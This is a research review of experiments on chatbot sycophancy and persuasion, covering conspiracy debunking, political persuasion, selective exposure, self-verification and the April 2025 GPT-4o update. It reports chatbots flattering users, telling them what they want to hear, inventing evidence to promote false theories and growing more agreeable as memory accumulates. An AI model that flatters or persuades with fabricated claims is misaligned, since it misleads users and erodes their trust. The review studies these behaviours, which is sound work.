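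Cheng and colleagues had no such control, so some or all of the harm they found could be of this kind. Batista and Griffiths had none either. Their participants learned less from the default chatbot than they could have, but may still have learned more than they would have without a chatbot.

The comparison with a no-chat control doesn't show that sycophancy is harmless, however. Across tasks and chatbots, each extra percentage point of supporting arguments was associated with about 0.01 SD less convergence. If that trend held for a chatbot that gave both sides equally, the chatbot would narrow the gap by about 0.35 SD instead of 0.22. This extrapolation is rough, and convergence isn't always an improvement, but it suggests that users of the default chatbot also lose some of the benefit of advice.

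The missing control can't explain the results of Rathje and colleagues, because their comparison group talked about pets. The two experiments hardly conflict on the default chatbot, which did not reliably make political views more extreme and made decisions less extreme. They differ on chatbots told to agree, which made political views more extreme but left decisions unchanged. The political chatbot may have been more one-sided than the more sycophantic chatbot of Conlon and Schwardmann, which still made almost a quarter of its points for the other side. This explanation is untested because the two experiments share no measure of one-sidedness.

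The studies also measured different outcomes. Rathje and colleagues measured attitudes and certainty, which people could change without consequence, while most of the 30 tasks could affect someone's pay. Conlon and Schwardmann partly test whether this difference matters, because they measured both decisions and confidence in the same people. The more sycophantic chatbot widened the gap in confidence but not the gap in decisions, so conclusions about the same chatbot can depend on which outcome is measured.

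Participants in the experiment had little personal stake in their decisions, since they had first seen each problem a few minutes earlier and their answers had little to do with who they were. A quarrel with a sister, by contrast, involves someone's picture of herself. The tasks closest to that kind of problem were the eight moral ones, such as the dictator game. On these, the default chatbot narrowed the gap by only 0.07 SD, with a margin of error twice as large. This estimate is too imprecise to show whether moral decisions differ from the others.

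The chatbots also received an unusually fair account of the problem. About 86% of participants sent the prewritten opening message unchanged, so their chatbots started with the researchers' description, and the user added only which way she leaned. Someone who asks about her own quarrel gives only her version, which could lead even an impartial chatbot to take her side. Researchers could separate the effect of a one-sided account from that of personal stakes by having both people in a real quarrel write an account. Some participants would then discuss their own version with a chatbot, others would discuss a version combining both, and the rest would not use a chatbot.

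The chats averaged only three minutes, but this can't explain much of the conflict, because the experiments on quarrels and politics also used brief conversations. Length may matter more for the users who became convinced of outlandish ideas. Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that either chatbot's effect changed over the ten tasks. But each participant talked to the chatbots for only about 20 minutes in total, on six or seven unrelated subjects, and never returned to a belief that an earlier conversation had strengthened.

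## Chatbots that change minds by disagreeing

In the 30-decision experiment, the default chatbot pulled people back from their first leaning even though it mostly took their side. Other researchers have told chatbots to argue against what a person has just said she believes. If such a chatbot changes her mind, neither agreement nor group pressure can explain it, because the chatbot disagrees with her and is only one machine.

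The prediction that a lone opponent exerts little pressure came from a task in which people could see the right answer. Someone who believes that the government killed President Kennedy cannot check her belief by looking, so one well-informed opponent could affect her much more.

### Arguing with believers in conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into a short statement, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Some then talked for three rounds, about eight minutes, with a chatbot that had been given their reasons and instructed to talk them out of the theory. The others chatted with it about an unrelated topic.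 All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

The debunking conversation lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the unrelated chat did in the first of two experiments, and by 12.3 points more in the second. People who had argued with the chatbot lost about a fifth of their belief, though most were still believers afterwards. In the first experiment, 27.4% of them ended below the middle of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. The effect was smaller for people who considered the theory more important to their view of the world. Among those who rated it most important, belief fell by only 5.8 points relative to the control group.

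The researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and found no sign that belief had risen again. This makes it less likely that participants had only gone along with the chatbot during the conversation. But the same researchers ran the follow-up, so some participants may still have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

The published figures later needed correcting. In *Science*'s 2026 notice, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Meagan Phelan explains that the screening rules differed between the paper and its analysis, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The September 2026 version of the data archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, cuts the number of believers in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044. Belief still drops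 by about 20%, and the drop still lasts two months. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the results in two independent experiments. The finding looks sound, but the more detailed figures above come from the original analysis and may change slightly.

The method has also worked on less familiar theories. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tried it within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, found that it also worked on antisemitic theories, where prejudice might be expected to make people ignore facts.

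### Removing the facts

A debunking chatbot supplies evidence, but it is also patient, courteous and attentive to the reasons people give. In *Just the facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2025) tested which of these matters by assigning each of 1,297 people to one of eight versions of the conversation.

Most of the changes made little difference. Belief still fell when the researchers told people that the chatbot aimed to change their minds, when they asked people to debate it, when it was concise, and when it offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. The chatbot failed only when it had to persuade people without presenting counterevidence. Participants who felt persuaded mostly credited the chatbot's evidence and reasoning.

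With only about 160 people per version, the experiment could have missed a small effect of persuasion without evidence. Still, the pattern matches the political experiments of Rathje and colleagues, where facts also seemed to matter more than validation. Facts seem to account for most of the persuasion whether the chatbot agrees or disagrees with the user.

The result for people who knew the chatbot's aim also suggests that the facts persuaded them. A compliment can lose its force when the motive is obvious, but a fact about the melting point of steel is just as relevant to a theory about the collapse of the World Trade Center when the person citing it openly wants to win the argument.

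### Arguing for a theory that is false

If facts persuade because people can tell that they are true, a chatbot should be better at debunking a false theory than at spreading one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 2026). Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot then argued for or against it. A fact-checking program classified 91% of the theories as false.

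In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. In the second, they used the standard version, and in the third, they instructed the standard version to use only accurate arguments. In the fourth, they used four newer models with their normal safeguards and explicitly allowed them to invent evidence. The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

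| Chatbot | Argued for the theory | Argued against it | False claims when told to argue for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | not stated | 3.6% |

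With most models, promoting a theory worked about as well as debunking it, probably because nobody can check a dozen claims in the middle of a conversation. Debunking did produce more large changes. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it.

Participants in these experiments had picked theories they found partly believable, so the chatbot that argued for the theory was closer to taking their side. In the first experiment, they rated this chatbot as more collaborative and its arguments as stronger, but it moved them 13.6 points, compared with 12.1 for the debunking chatbot, a difference that could easily be chance. Their preference for the affirming chatbot is also uncertain, because the ratings favoured the debunking chatbot when the researchers pooled all four experiments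 and kept only the conversations in which the chatbot followed its instructions.

GPT-5.2 mostly did not follow the instruction to mislead. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations where it was told to promote it, and refused in another 15.6%. Telling GPT-4o to be accurate had a similar but weaker effect. In about 15% of conversations, it did not argue for the theory, and often argued against it. In the rest, it had about 64% of the standard model's influence, or roughly 7 to 8 points, while making few false claims. It picked suggestive facts and left out the context, much like the factual but sycophantic chatbot in the simulations by Chandra and colleagues.

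After the experiment, the researchers told people that the chatbot had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. So a contradicting conversation easily undid the affirming one just before it, although it helped that people now knew the first chatbot had deceived them.

### Political persuasion and the number of facts

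*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; also published in *Science*) reports the largest experiments on persuasion by chatbots. In these experiments, 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The model was told to persuade the person of a particular position, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no conversation.

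The average effect was 9.4 points on a 0-to-100 scale. Among people who initially disagreed with the chatbot's position, it was 15.2 points. Disagreement didn't stop the chatbot from persuading them, but the larger effect doesn't show that disagreement makes a chatbot more persuasive, because these people had more room to move. In the first experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. The effects of debunking faded less, perhaps because the facts about a past event stay the same, while people keep hearing new arguments about taxes and immigration.

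Hackenburg and colleagues varied the chatbots in several ways to see what made them more persuasive.

| Change to the chatbot | Extra persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Told to give facts and evidence | +2.29 |
| Next-best strategy | +1.37 |
| Ten times more computing power used in training | +1.59 |
| Sends the likeliest to persuade of at least 12 draft replies, open models | +2.32 |
| The same, commercial models | +0.63 |
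| Given personal information about the user | +0.43 |

The first two rows compare particular strategies with an instruction only to be as persuasive as possible. Another strategy was social proof, in which the chatbot stressed that other people, especially similar or important ones, held the position. The next-best strategy added 1.37 points, so social proof added at most that much. Plain evidence was therefore more persuasive than Cialdini's principle in a direct comparison. This is not quite a fair test of social proof, though, because hearing from a chatbot that most people agree is a much weaker influence than watching them agree.

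Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between chatbot versions. The researchers assigned the strategies at random but did not directly control the number of claims, so some other feature of fact-filled conversations, such as sounding well informed, could explain part of the association.

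Chatbots also became less accurate when they gave more facts. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to give information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Accuracy may drop because a chatbot that has to produce 25 claims in a few minutes runs out of accurate ones. The combinations that persuaded best moved people by 15.9 points, and about 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate. But the false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. Telling one model to use fabricated information made it less accurate without making it more persuasive. In the conspiracy experiments too, Claude invented far less than Gemini and Grok did and raised belief at least as much.

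Persuasion by a single AI could still depend on a social bond, but a human persuader should be better at forming one. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI and human persuaders in live text conversations about British politics. The AI did better, even though the most persuasive people were given time to prepare and large cash incentives. Text removes a person's face and voice, so the result may not apply to face-to-face conversation.

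### When the chatbot seems to be human, or partisan

In the quarrel experiments, an AI label did not make approval noticeably less influential. Debunking conversations can test whether the label makes contradiction less influential. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some of 955 people that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. In each group, the chatbot wrote either in its usual style or in a more human one.

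Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, and belief in other poorly supported ideas, such as pseudoscience, by about 5. Neither the label nor the style made a detectable difference. The label "expert" could apply to a human or an AI, but 45% of the people in that group later wrote about a human, and only 21% suspected an AI. Leaving out those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

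Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*. Their 554 American and British participants, who all had negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine, discussed a conspiracy theory about the pandemic with what they thought was either an AI or a person (a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training). Belief fell by 7 points among participants who thought they were talking to an AI and by about 13 among those who thought they were talking to a person. Ballot and colleagues had predicted that people would be less defensive with a machine, but participants found the supposed AI more threatening and less neutral than the supposed human.

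The difference between the two experiments is too large for imprecision to explain. Boissin and colleagues measured the gap between the two kinds of belief to within about 2.4 points, and their label comparison should have been about as precise, so they would probably have noticed a six-point gap. One possible problem is that Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, which left about 180 in that group, but had no similar reason to exclude anyone from the AI group. If those 87 had been included and their beliefs had changed as much as the AI group's, the gap would have shrunk from 5.9 points to about 4. If their beliefs hadn't changed at all, it would have been less than 2.

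Ballot and colleagues suggest that people care more about the source when the subject is their own health, and that public opinion of chatbots has worsened. The choice of human may matter too, since someone who distrusts official accounts of the pandemic could be wary of an expert but not of a student. The AI label reduced the chatbot's influence without removing it, and its arguments persuaded even people who thought it was biased.

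A warning about political bias also makes a chatbot less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic belief that most economists reject, such as the idea that trade deficits shrink a country's wealth. Without a warning, agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.86 points when people first read that the chatbot's training data favoured the opposing party and saw a picture of OpenAI's head with one of that party's politicians. The warning therefore made the drop 28% smaller. The study had no group that skipped the chat, so some of the drop in every group may have come from answering the same question twice.

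People who read this warning kept listening, and they wrote and argued more. A warning that mentioned bias without naming a party reduced persuasion less, so the effect apparently depended on whose side the chatbot seemed to be on as well as how reliable it seemed.

### Agreeing first

Research on ingratiation suggests a more devious strategy. A manipulator could have a chatbot agree with users for a while before steering them toward a different view, much as a salesman may admire a customer's taste before trying to change her mind. If agreement builds liking and trust, the same argument should then be more persuasive.

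Experiments with human persuaders at first seemed to support this. Kalla and Broockman (2020), in *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation*, studied canvassers who talked to voters about immigration. Arguments alone had no detectable effect. When the canvassers also listened without judging and exchanged personal stories, voters' attitudes improved a little, and the change lasted at least four months. But either the sympathetic listening or the stories could have produced the effect.

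In *Listen for a change?*, Santoro, Broockman and colleagues varied whether the persuader listened well and without judgment and, independently, whether he or she told a persuasive story. The story changed attitudes. Good listening made people think better of the persuader, but it did not make the story more persuasive. Ingratiation research found a similar split.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested several chatbot strategies, including one that drew out and listened to the user's views before offering any arguments. It persuaded people less than the plain instruction to be persuasive. That doesn't show that listening itself makes a chatbot less persuasive, because a chatbot that uses its first turns to listen has fewer left for facts. A better comparison keeps the facts and removes the warmth. According to Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024),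 David Rand described follow-up work in which a debunking chatbot did just as well without politeness and rapport. Conlon and Schwardmann also found no sign that flattery made opposing points easier to accept.

The main exception is Sasaki and Inaba's experiment, in which a friendly chat beforehand increased attitude change. But people had that chat with Yuu, the trusted companion who later gave way, and not with the chatbot trying to persuade them, so the experiment doesn't show whether flattery from the persuader would have the same effect.

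Agreement could also help a manipulator indirectly, by raising trust. In the experiments on uncertain believers, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction. Each additional standard deviation of trust went with a 5.4-point wider gap between the effects of arguing for a theory and arguing against it. In the first of these experiments, trust in AI rose by 0.33 SD after a chatbot argued for the theory and by 0.23 SD after one argued against it. Even if trust causes persuasion, the 0.1 SD difference would widen that gap by only about half a point.

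This calculation covers only one short conversation, and a manipulator might be willing to take longer. No published experiment appears to have had a chatbot agree with people for weeks and then argue against them. Researchers could assign people to a month of daily chats with either an agreeable or a neutral chatbot, then give everyone the same arguments. They would need to choose a harmless subject and correct any false impressions afterwards. Until someone runs such a test, agreeing first seems to be a poor way to change people's minds, though a good way to be liked, so a chatbot designed to persuade can present evidence from the start.

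### What people will say in public

Nearly all of this influence looks informational, because the conversations were private and the chatbots' effect depended mainly on how much evidence they supplied. But informational influence also depends on whose evidence people are willing to accept, and social ties affect that. A chatbot loses part of its effect when it seems to belong to the other party, and may gain some when it seems to be a human student.

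Normative influence appears more clearly when people have an audience. In their fourth experiment, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they were to share it. The proportion of people who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after a chatbot argued against it. When the chatbot argued for the theory, the proportion rose by less than 9 points with Claude and Grok, and by about 4 with Gemini. None of these increases was statistically reliable, although all three models had raised private belief by at least 16 points.

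People here came to believe something they would not say, whereas conformity research is usually concerned with people who say what they do not believe, as Asch's students did. The researchers suggest that people are more careful about what they post than about what they think because sharing a false story can damage their reputation. Among people whose private belief had not moved towards the chatbot's side, the debunking conversations also had more effect on sharing than the promoting ones. Perhaps these people had learned how the theory would look to a sceptical reader. The posts were imaginary and the answers only stated intentions, but if people behave this way online, the pressure comes from the friends and strangers who might read the post, and the chatbot only tells people what those readers could say in reply.

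## Why people return to chatbots that agree, and what repeated use does

The sixth prediction is that people choose sources that agree with them. A chatbot can change people's minds without agreeing with them, but agreement could affect which chatbot they return to. If it does, even a small effect on their views from each conversation could add up over months of use.

### Choosing information that agrees

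Psychologists call the habit of seeking out agreeable information "selective exposure". The usual explanation comes from Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people avoid evidence against a decision or belief they are committed to because it makes them uncomfortable. In a typical experiment, participants state an opinion and then choose what to read from a list of titles, half of which support that opinion. In a 1961 experiment, mothers said whether heredity or environment mattered more to a child's development, then chose a speech to hear. They overwhelmingly picked the one that favoured their own view.

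*Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) pooled results from 300 samples. On average, people preferred information that agreed with their views by 0.36 SD, which made them almost twice as likely to choose it as opposing information. Albarracín took some comfort from the results, telling the Illinois News Bureau that people are willing to look at the other side about one time in three.

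The average hides large differences between situations.

| Situation | Preference for agreeing information (SD) |
|---|---|
| The issue touches the person's values | 0.51 |
| The issue does not | 0.24 |
| Low confidence in one's own view | 0.45 |
| High confidence | 0.23 |
| Agreeing information is more useful for the task | 0.54 |
| Opposing information is more useful | −0.39 |
| The information on offer looks poor | about 0 |

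The preference for agreement reversed when opposing information was more useful for something people had to do, such as preparing for a debate. Only 11 samples tested this, but the reversal was large. Albarracín's everyday example is a buyer who loves a house and still has it inspected. High stakes alone don't seem to be enough, since the preference was no weaker when people chose information about matters with real consequences for them, such as their health or career.

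For chatbots, this predicts that a lawyer checking a contract will want one that finds mistakes, while someone who has quarrelled with her sister will want one that takes her side. The quarrel involves her values, she may be unsure of herself, and criticism wouldn't obviously help her with any task.

The results on confidence suggest that receiving agreement might reduce the desire for more of it. If an agreeing chatbot makes its user surer, she should feel less need for further support. Hart and colleagues also found a weaker preference for agreement among people who had just received support (0.16 SD, against 0.38 for people who had received neither support nor a challenge). But that difference came from comparing separate studies. Studies that varied whether people received support showed no reliable effect, whereas the effect of confidence also appeared within studies.

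These experiments have limited application to chatbots because participants could tell from the titles which side each article took, and chatbots carry no such label. In the political experiments by Rathje and colleagues, people thought the sycophantic chatbot was unbiased. People who want the truth may therefore return to the same agreeable chatbot as people who want support, because they think it is fair.

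### Wanting criticism that fits

The psychologist William Swann proposed that people want others to see them as they see themselves, even when their opinion of themselves is low, a motive he calls self-verification. A stable self-image helps them predict how others will treat them, and an evaluation that contradicts it is unsettling. The rival theory, self-enhancement, holds that everyone prefers praise. The two theories differ only about people who think badly of themselves, such as a man who believes he is disorganised. Self-verification predicts that he will prefer a colleague who agrees with him to one who admires his efficiency.

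Kwang and Swann (2010), in *Do People Embrace Praise Even When They Feel Unworthy?*, pooled the studies that could be used to distinguish between the theories. The table's first column of figures shows how strongly people favoured praise regardless of their self-image, and the second shows how strongly they favoured feedback that matched it. The figures are correlations, so 0 means no preference.

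| Response | Favoured praise | Favoured a match |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings after feedback | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Judging and interpreting feedback | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Ratings of how much they wanted to see feedback | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Actual choice of feedback | 0.18 | 0.32 |

Praise made people feel better even when they did not believe it. When people rated how much they wanted each piece of feedback, praise had more influence, but when they had to choose one, it mattered more whether the feedback matched their view of themselves. The evidence on choices comes from only six studies with about 490 people, and the results varied a good deal. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a favourable rating predicts what someone will choose.

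Kwang and Swann also found that people gave up self-verification when criticism might mean rejection. Dating couples, for whom a low opinion may be the first sign of a break-up, had better relationships when partners thought well of each other. Married people reported more intimacy and were less likely to separate when their spouse's view of their specific traits matched their own.

A chatbot cannot leave its user, so the risk of rejection is low, and people who think badly of themselves will probably feel free to seek confirmation of that view from it. Suppose a woman who believes she writes poorly shows a chatbot her essay, and it calls the essay brilliant. She would probably enjoy the compliment but doubt it, and might take her next essay to a blunter chatbot. A confident writer would probably enjoy the same compliment, believe it and come back. Both writers could give the chatbot a high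 rating at the end of that first chat.

Praise and agreement also conflict for the self-critical writer. If she says she is hopeless at writing, a chatbot can flatter her only by contradicting her. A chatbot that agrees with everything would confirm her low opinion of herself, and self-verification theory predicts that she would find it credible.

Ashokkumar and Swann (2020) go further in *The Saboteur Within*, arguing that self-verification can make praise "toxic". In *Consistency over flattery*, Ayduk and colleagues question the finding that people's emotional responses favour praise, because the studies behind it relied entirely on self-reported feelings. Their own evidence comes from less deliberate responses to feedback. The same objection applies to chatbot research, since nearly everything known about how users feel towards chatbots comes from questionnaires.

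Researchers could test Swann's theory by asking people to rate their own writing, letting them try a flattering and a blunt chatbot, and then having them choose one to review a job application. If the theory is right, people with a low opinion of their writing should choose the blunt chatbot more often than confident writers do, even if both groups say they enjoyed the flattery.

### More agreement without more approval

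*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, one was told to be mildly sycophantic, and one was told to be strongly sycophantic. The "objective" version was told to judge claims on their merits, stay respectful, and change its position only if the user gave a good reason.

The researchers first ran standard tests on all four versions. The default version was already quite sycophantic, agreeing with users' stated views in 72–80% of cases, where an even-handed model would agree in about 50%. The instructions did not affect general knowledge scores, which were 53–54% for all four versions when there was no user pressure. But when a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the strongly sycophantic version nearly always ended up agreeing. Given two opposing accounts of the same quarrel, it absolved both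 sides in 63% of cases, compared with 25% for the default version and 19% for the objective one.

Two hundred Americans then each discussed three policy questions with one of the versions, including whether a four-day working week should become standard. The last two columns show how much higher participants rated each of the other versions than the objective one, on five-point scales.

| Version | Accepted the user's framing | Correct after repeated pressure | Respect | Satisfaction |
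|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 20% | 82% | – | – |
| Default | 50% | 60% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 59% | 45% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 72% | 9% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People liked the objective version least and trusted it less than the default one. Making the chatbot more sycophantic than the default did not detectably increase respect, satisfaction or trust. Earlier studies disagreed about whether users want sycophancy largely because some compared an agreeing chatbot with a challenging one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with a default one. Naveed and Fain made both comparisons in one experiment. Approval seems to rise between a challenging chatbot and an ordinary one, then level off as the chatbot becomes more sycophantic.

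The "accuracy-approval gap" in Naveed and Fain's title compares accuracy on test questions with approval in conversations about policy, where no answer was simply correct. Participants therefore never chose a false answer over a true one. They may have disliked the disagreement itself or the way the objective version expressed it, and the instructions changed both at once.

Participants' behaviour also differed less between versions than their ratings did. They exchanged an average of 3.57 messages with the objective version and between 3.28 and 3.41 with the others, a difference that could easily be chance. They changed their opinion in about 37% of discussions, with no reliable difference between versions. Confidence fell after 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% with the default one, but it also fell after 9.7% of discussions with the strongly sycophantic version,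 so disagreement alone doesn't explain the pattern.

In a second experiment, 198 people drafted two emails, such as a complaint about a noisy neighbour, and revised them after feedback from one of the chatbot versions. Those with the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 to 9 for the others. An AI grader scored the revised emails 0.24 to 0.34 points higher than the drafts on a five-point scale, and final quality did not differ reliably between chatbot versions. Selective exposure research suggests that people seek criticism when it is useful, but these participants had no obvious sign that it was.

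Most evidence of demand for agreeing chatbots comes from asking people questions such as whether they would use a chatbot again. A participant who says yes gives up nothing by doing so and may only mean that she enjoyed the chat. The number of messages she sends is also weak evidence when she is paid to take part and has no other chatbot to use. A stricter test would let people try both an agreeing and a challenging chatbot on practice problems, show them their scores with each, and then let them choose one for a problem with real money at stake. If they scored better with the challenging chatbot but still chose the agreeing one, they would be giving up likely earnings for agreement.

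### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI unintentionally ran a much larger test of what users approve of when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users and also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Self-verification theory says a user may want a chatbot to agree with her doubts about herself, but that agreement could leave her feeling worse.

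In training, OpenAI combines several scores for each answer, including scores for correctness, safety and whether users like it. The April update added a score based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

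The formula from *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* shows how this could happen without any score being very large. Suppose a model endorses a user's mistake in 30% of its answers before training. The main score is one point lower for an endorsement than for a correction, and the score from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is one point higher. With β = 1, training on the main score alone would cut endorsements to about 14%. If the two scores count equally, they cancel out and endorsements stay at 30%, more than twice as many. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that a company can make its model more sycophantic by giving less weight to the score that discourages sycophancy.

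OpenAI could have acted on two warnings. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and the company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. But none of its pre-release checks tested for sycophancy. Its general tests looked good, and it released the update because the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it.

By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and its own monitoring had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. In the later account, it added that it would test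 for sycophancy before each release and would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when users' ratings were good.

The trial results seem to contradict the finding that users gain nothing from extra sycophancy, but sample size may explain the difference. Suppose that 65% of users approve of one version and 66% approve of another. With 50 people per version, about as many as in Naveed and Fain's groups, the standard error of the difference is almost 10 percentage points, so a one-point preference would be too small to detect. With 100,000 people per version, the standard error is about 0.2 points, and the preference would be clear. A company can therefore detect and train on a preference for agreement that is too weak to show up in an academic experiment. OpenAI has not said how many people took part or how large the preference was. The update also included other changes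 that users may have liked.

Users approved of the model in the trial but objected to it days later, which is harder to explain. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons record a reaction to one answer, and a compliment that pleases at first may grate with repetition. People may also notice flattery more readily when they see what a chatbot has told somebody else. Research on ingratiation has found that its effect depends partly on whether the person judging it is the target or an observer. OpenAI's accounts don't separate these possibilities. They are also the company's explanation of its own mistake, and it published no experiment showing how much the thumbs ratings contributed. The accounts do establish that favourable ratings helped a more sycophantic model reach the public.

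### Weeks with the same chatbot

Daily chatbot users may return for reasons that have little to do with agreement. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) draws on a survey of 204 people and 30 interviews with heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika, an AI companion app. They valued human qualities such as emotional resonance, but also constant availability and what the paper calls "inexhaustible tolerance". Tolerance resembles sycophancy but is not the same, because a chatbot can listen to the same worry many times without agreeing that it is justified.

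Some users care about the chatbots they return to. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* on research in which some users of AI companions grieved when an update changed the companion's personality. Withdrawing a sycophantic model may therefore hurt some people who had grown used to it. But Dolan (2026) describes, in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots*, a review of 12 studies that found no adequate evidence of true psychological attachment or a distinct addiction. The review did find that people formed bonds that mattered to them, and that the strength of their involvement varied widely.

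Repeated use also changes what the chatbot does. In a study described in Penn State's *AI-powered chatbots can become too agreeable over time, researchers report*, 38 people used a chatbot in their daily lives for two weeks. The researchers then gave five models those conversations as context and examined how they gave personal advice and explained politics. Four became more agreeable with the added context. Agreeableness increased most when a model had a short profile of the user stored in its memory. Models also mirrored a user's politics more when they could accurately infer those politics from the conversations.

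Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found more inappropriate agreement when a profile of the user came directly before the question. OpenAI wrote that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. The effect of memory probably depends on what a system stores and how it uses it. For example, a chatbot could give better medical answers if it has stored that a user is a nurse, but worse ones if it has stored that she distrusts vaccines.

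In a 1965 review of early research on selective exposure, Jonathan Freedman and David Sears distinguished deliberately choosing agreeable information from living where most information is agreeable. They thought the second was common, even though laboratory evidence for the first was weak at the time. A chatbot that adapts its answers to a user's politics could have a similar effect, because the user would get agreeable information without looking for a source that shares their views.

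A persistent user can get a similar result within one conversation. In Naveed and Fain's tests, a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer. When chatbots changed their answers, they usually did so early, so a real user would not need much patience.

These studies show how models change. To learn what repeated use does to people, researchers need to assign them to different chatbots and follow them for weeks, which few have done. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues ran one such experiment for three weeks, and they conclude from their studies that sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying. If so, people could return to an agreeing chatbot partly because friends, who sometimes disagree and have problems of their own, have come to seem like hard work. The number of people who could be affected is growing. Malwarebytes' *Asking AI for personal advice is a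 bad idea, Stanford study shows* (2026) cites a Pew survey in which 12% of American teenagers had turned to chatbots for emotional support.

### What cases of delusion can show

The most alarming reports concern people who came to believe something outlandish during long conversations with a chatbot. Allan Brooks, a Canadian, became convinced that he had made a momentous mathematical discovery. According to Malwarebytes, he talked with the chatbot for about 300 hours over three weeks, or roughly 14 hours a day. Participants in the 30-decision experiment spent about 20 minutes with their chatbots. No experiment comes close to reproducing what Brooks did, and trying to make someone delusional would be unethical.

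Researchers therefore rely on chat logs, which are better evidence than memory. A log shows who first raised an idea, whether the chatbot challenged it, and what the user wrote next. If a man asks whether his theory is nonsense and the chatbot assures him that it is a breakthrough, the log records that he sought a check and received false reassurance. Logs can also show signs that the user and the chatbot influenced each other, as they did in *The Dynamics of Delusion*.

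We can't tell from a chat log what would have happened without the chatbot. A person who is becoming manic may sleep less, talk more and develop grand ideas, and a chatbot is available at four in the morning. His messages would grow longer and stranger as the illness progressed, even if the replies had no effect on him. It's also possible that the illness starts independently and the chatbot makes it worse. Evidence that the user's and chatbot's messages influence each other doesn't establish that the chatbot caused the illness, because it can shape what an ill person writes about without having made him ill.

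Published cases are also a poor guide to how common the problem is. Suppose that two in every 10,000 adults develop a first psychosis each year for reasons unrelated to AI. OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million in the spring of 2025, so about 100,000 of them would become psychotic within a year anyway, and many would have been using ChatGPT at the time. Dozens or even hundreds of striking cases could appear without the chatbot having caused any. The chatbot could also cause thousands of additional cases that nobody would notice among so many. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need to know how often delusions develop in comparable people who use chatbots less, or who use less sycophantic ones.

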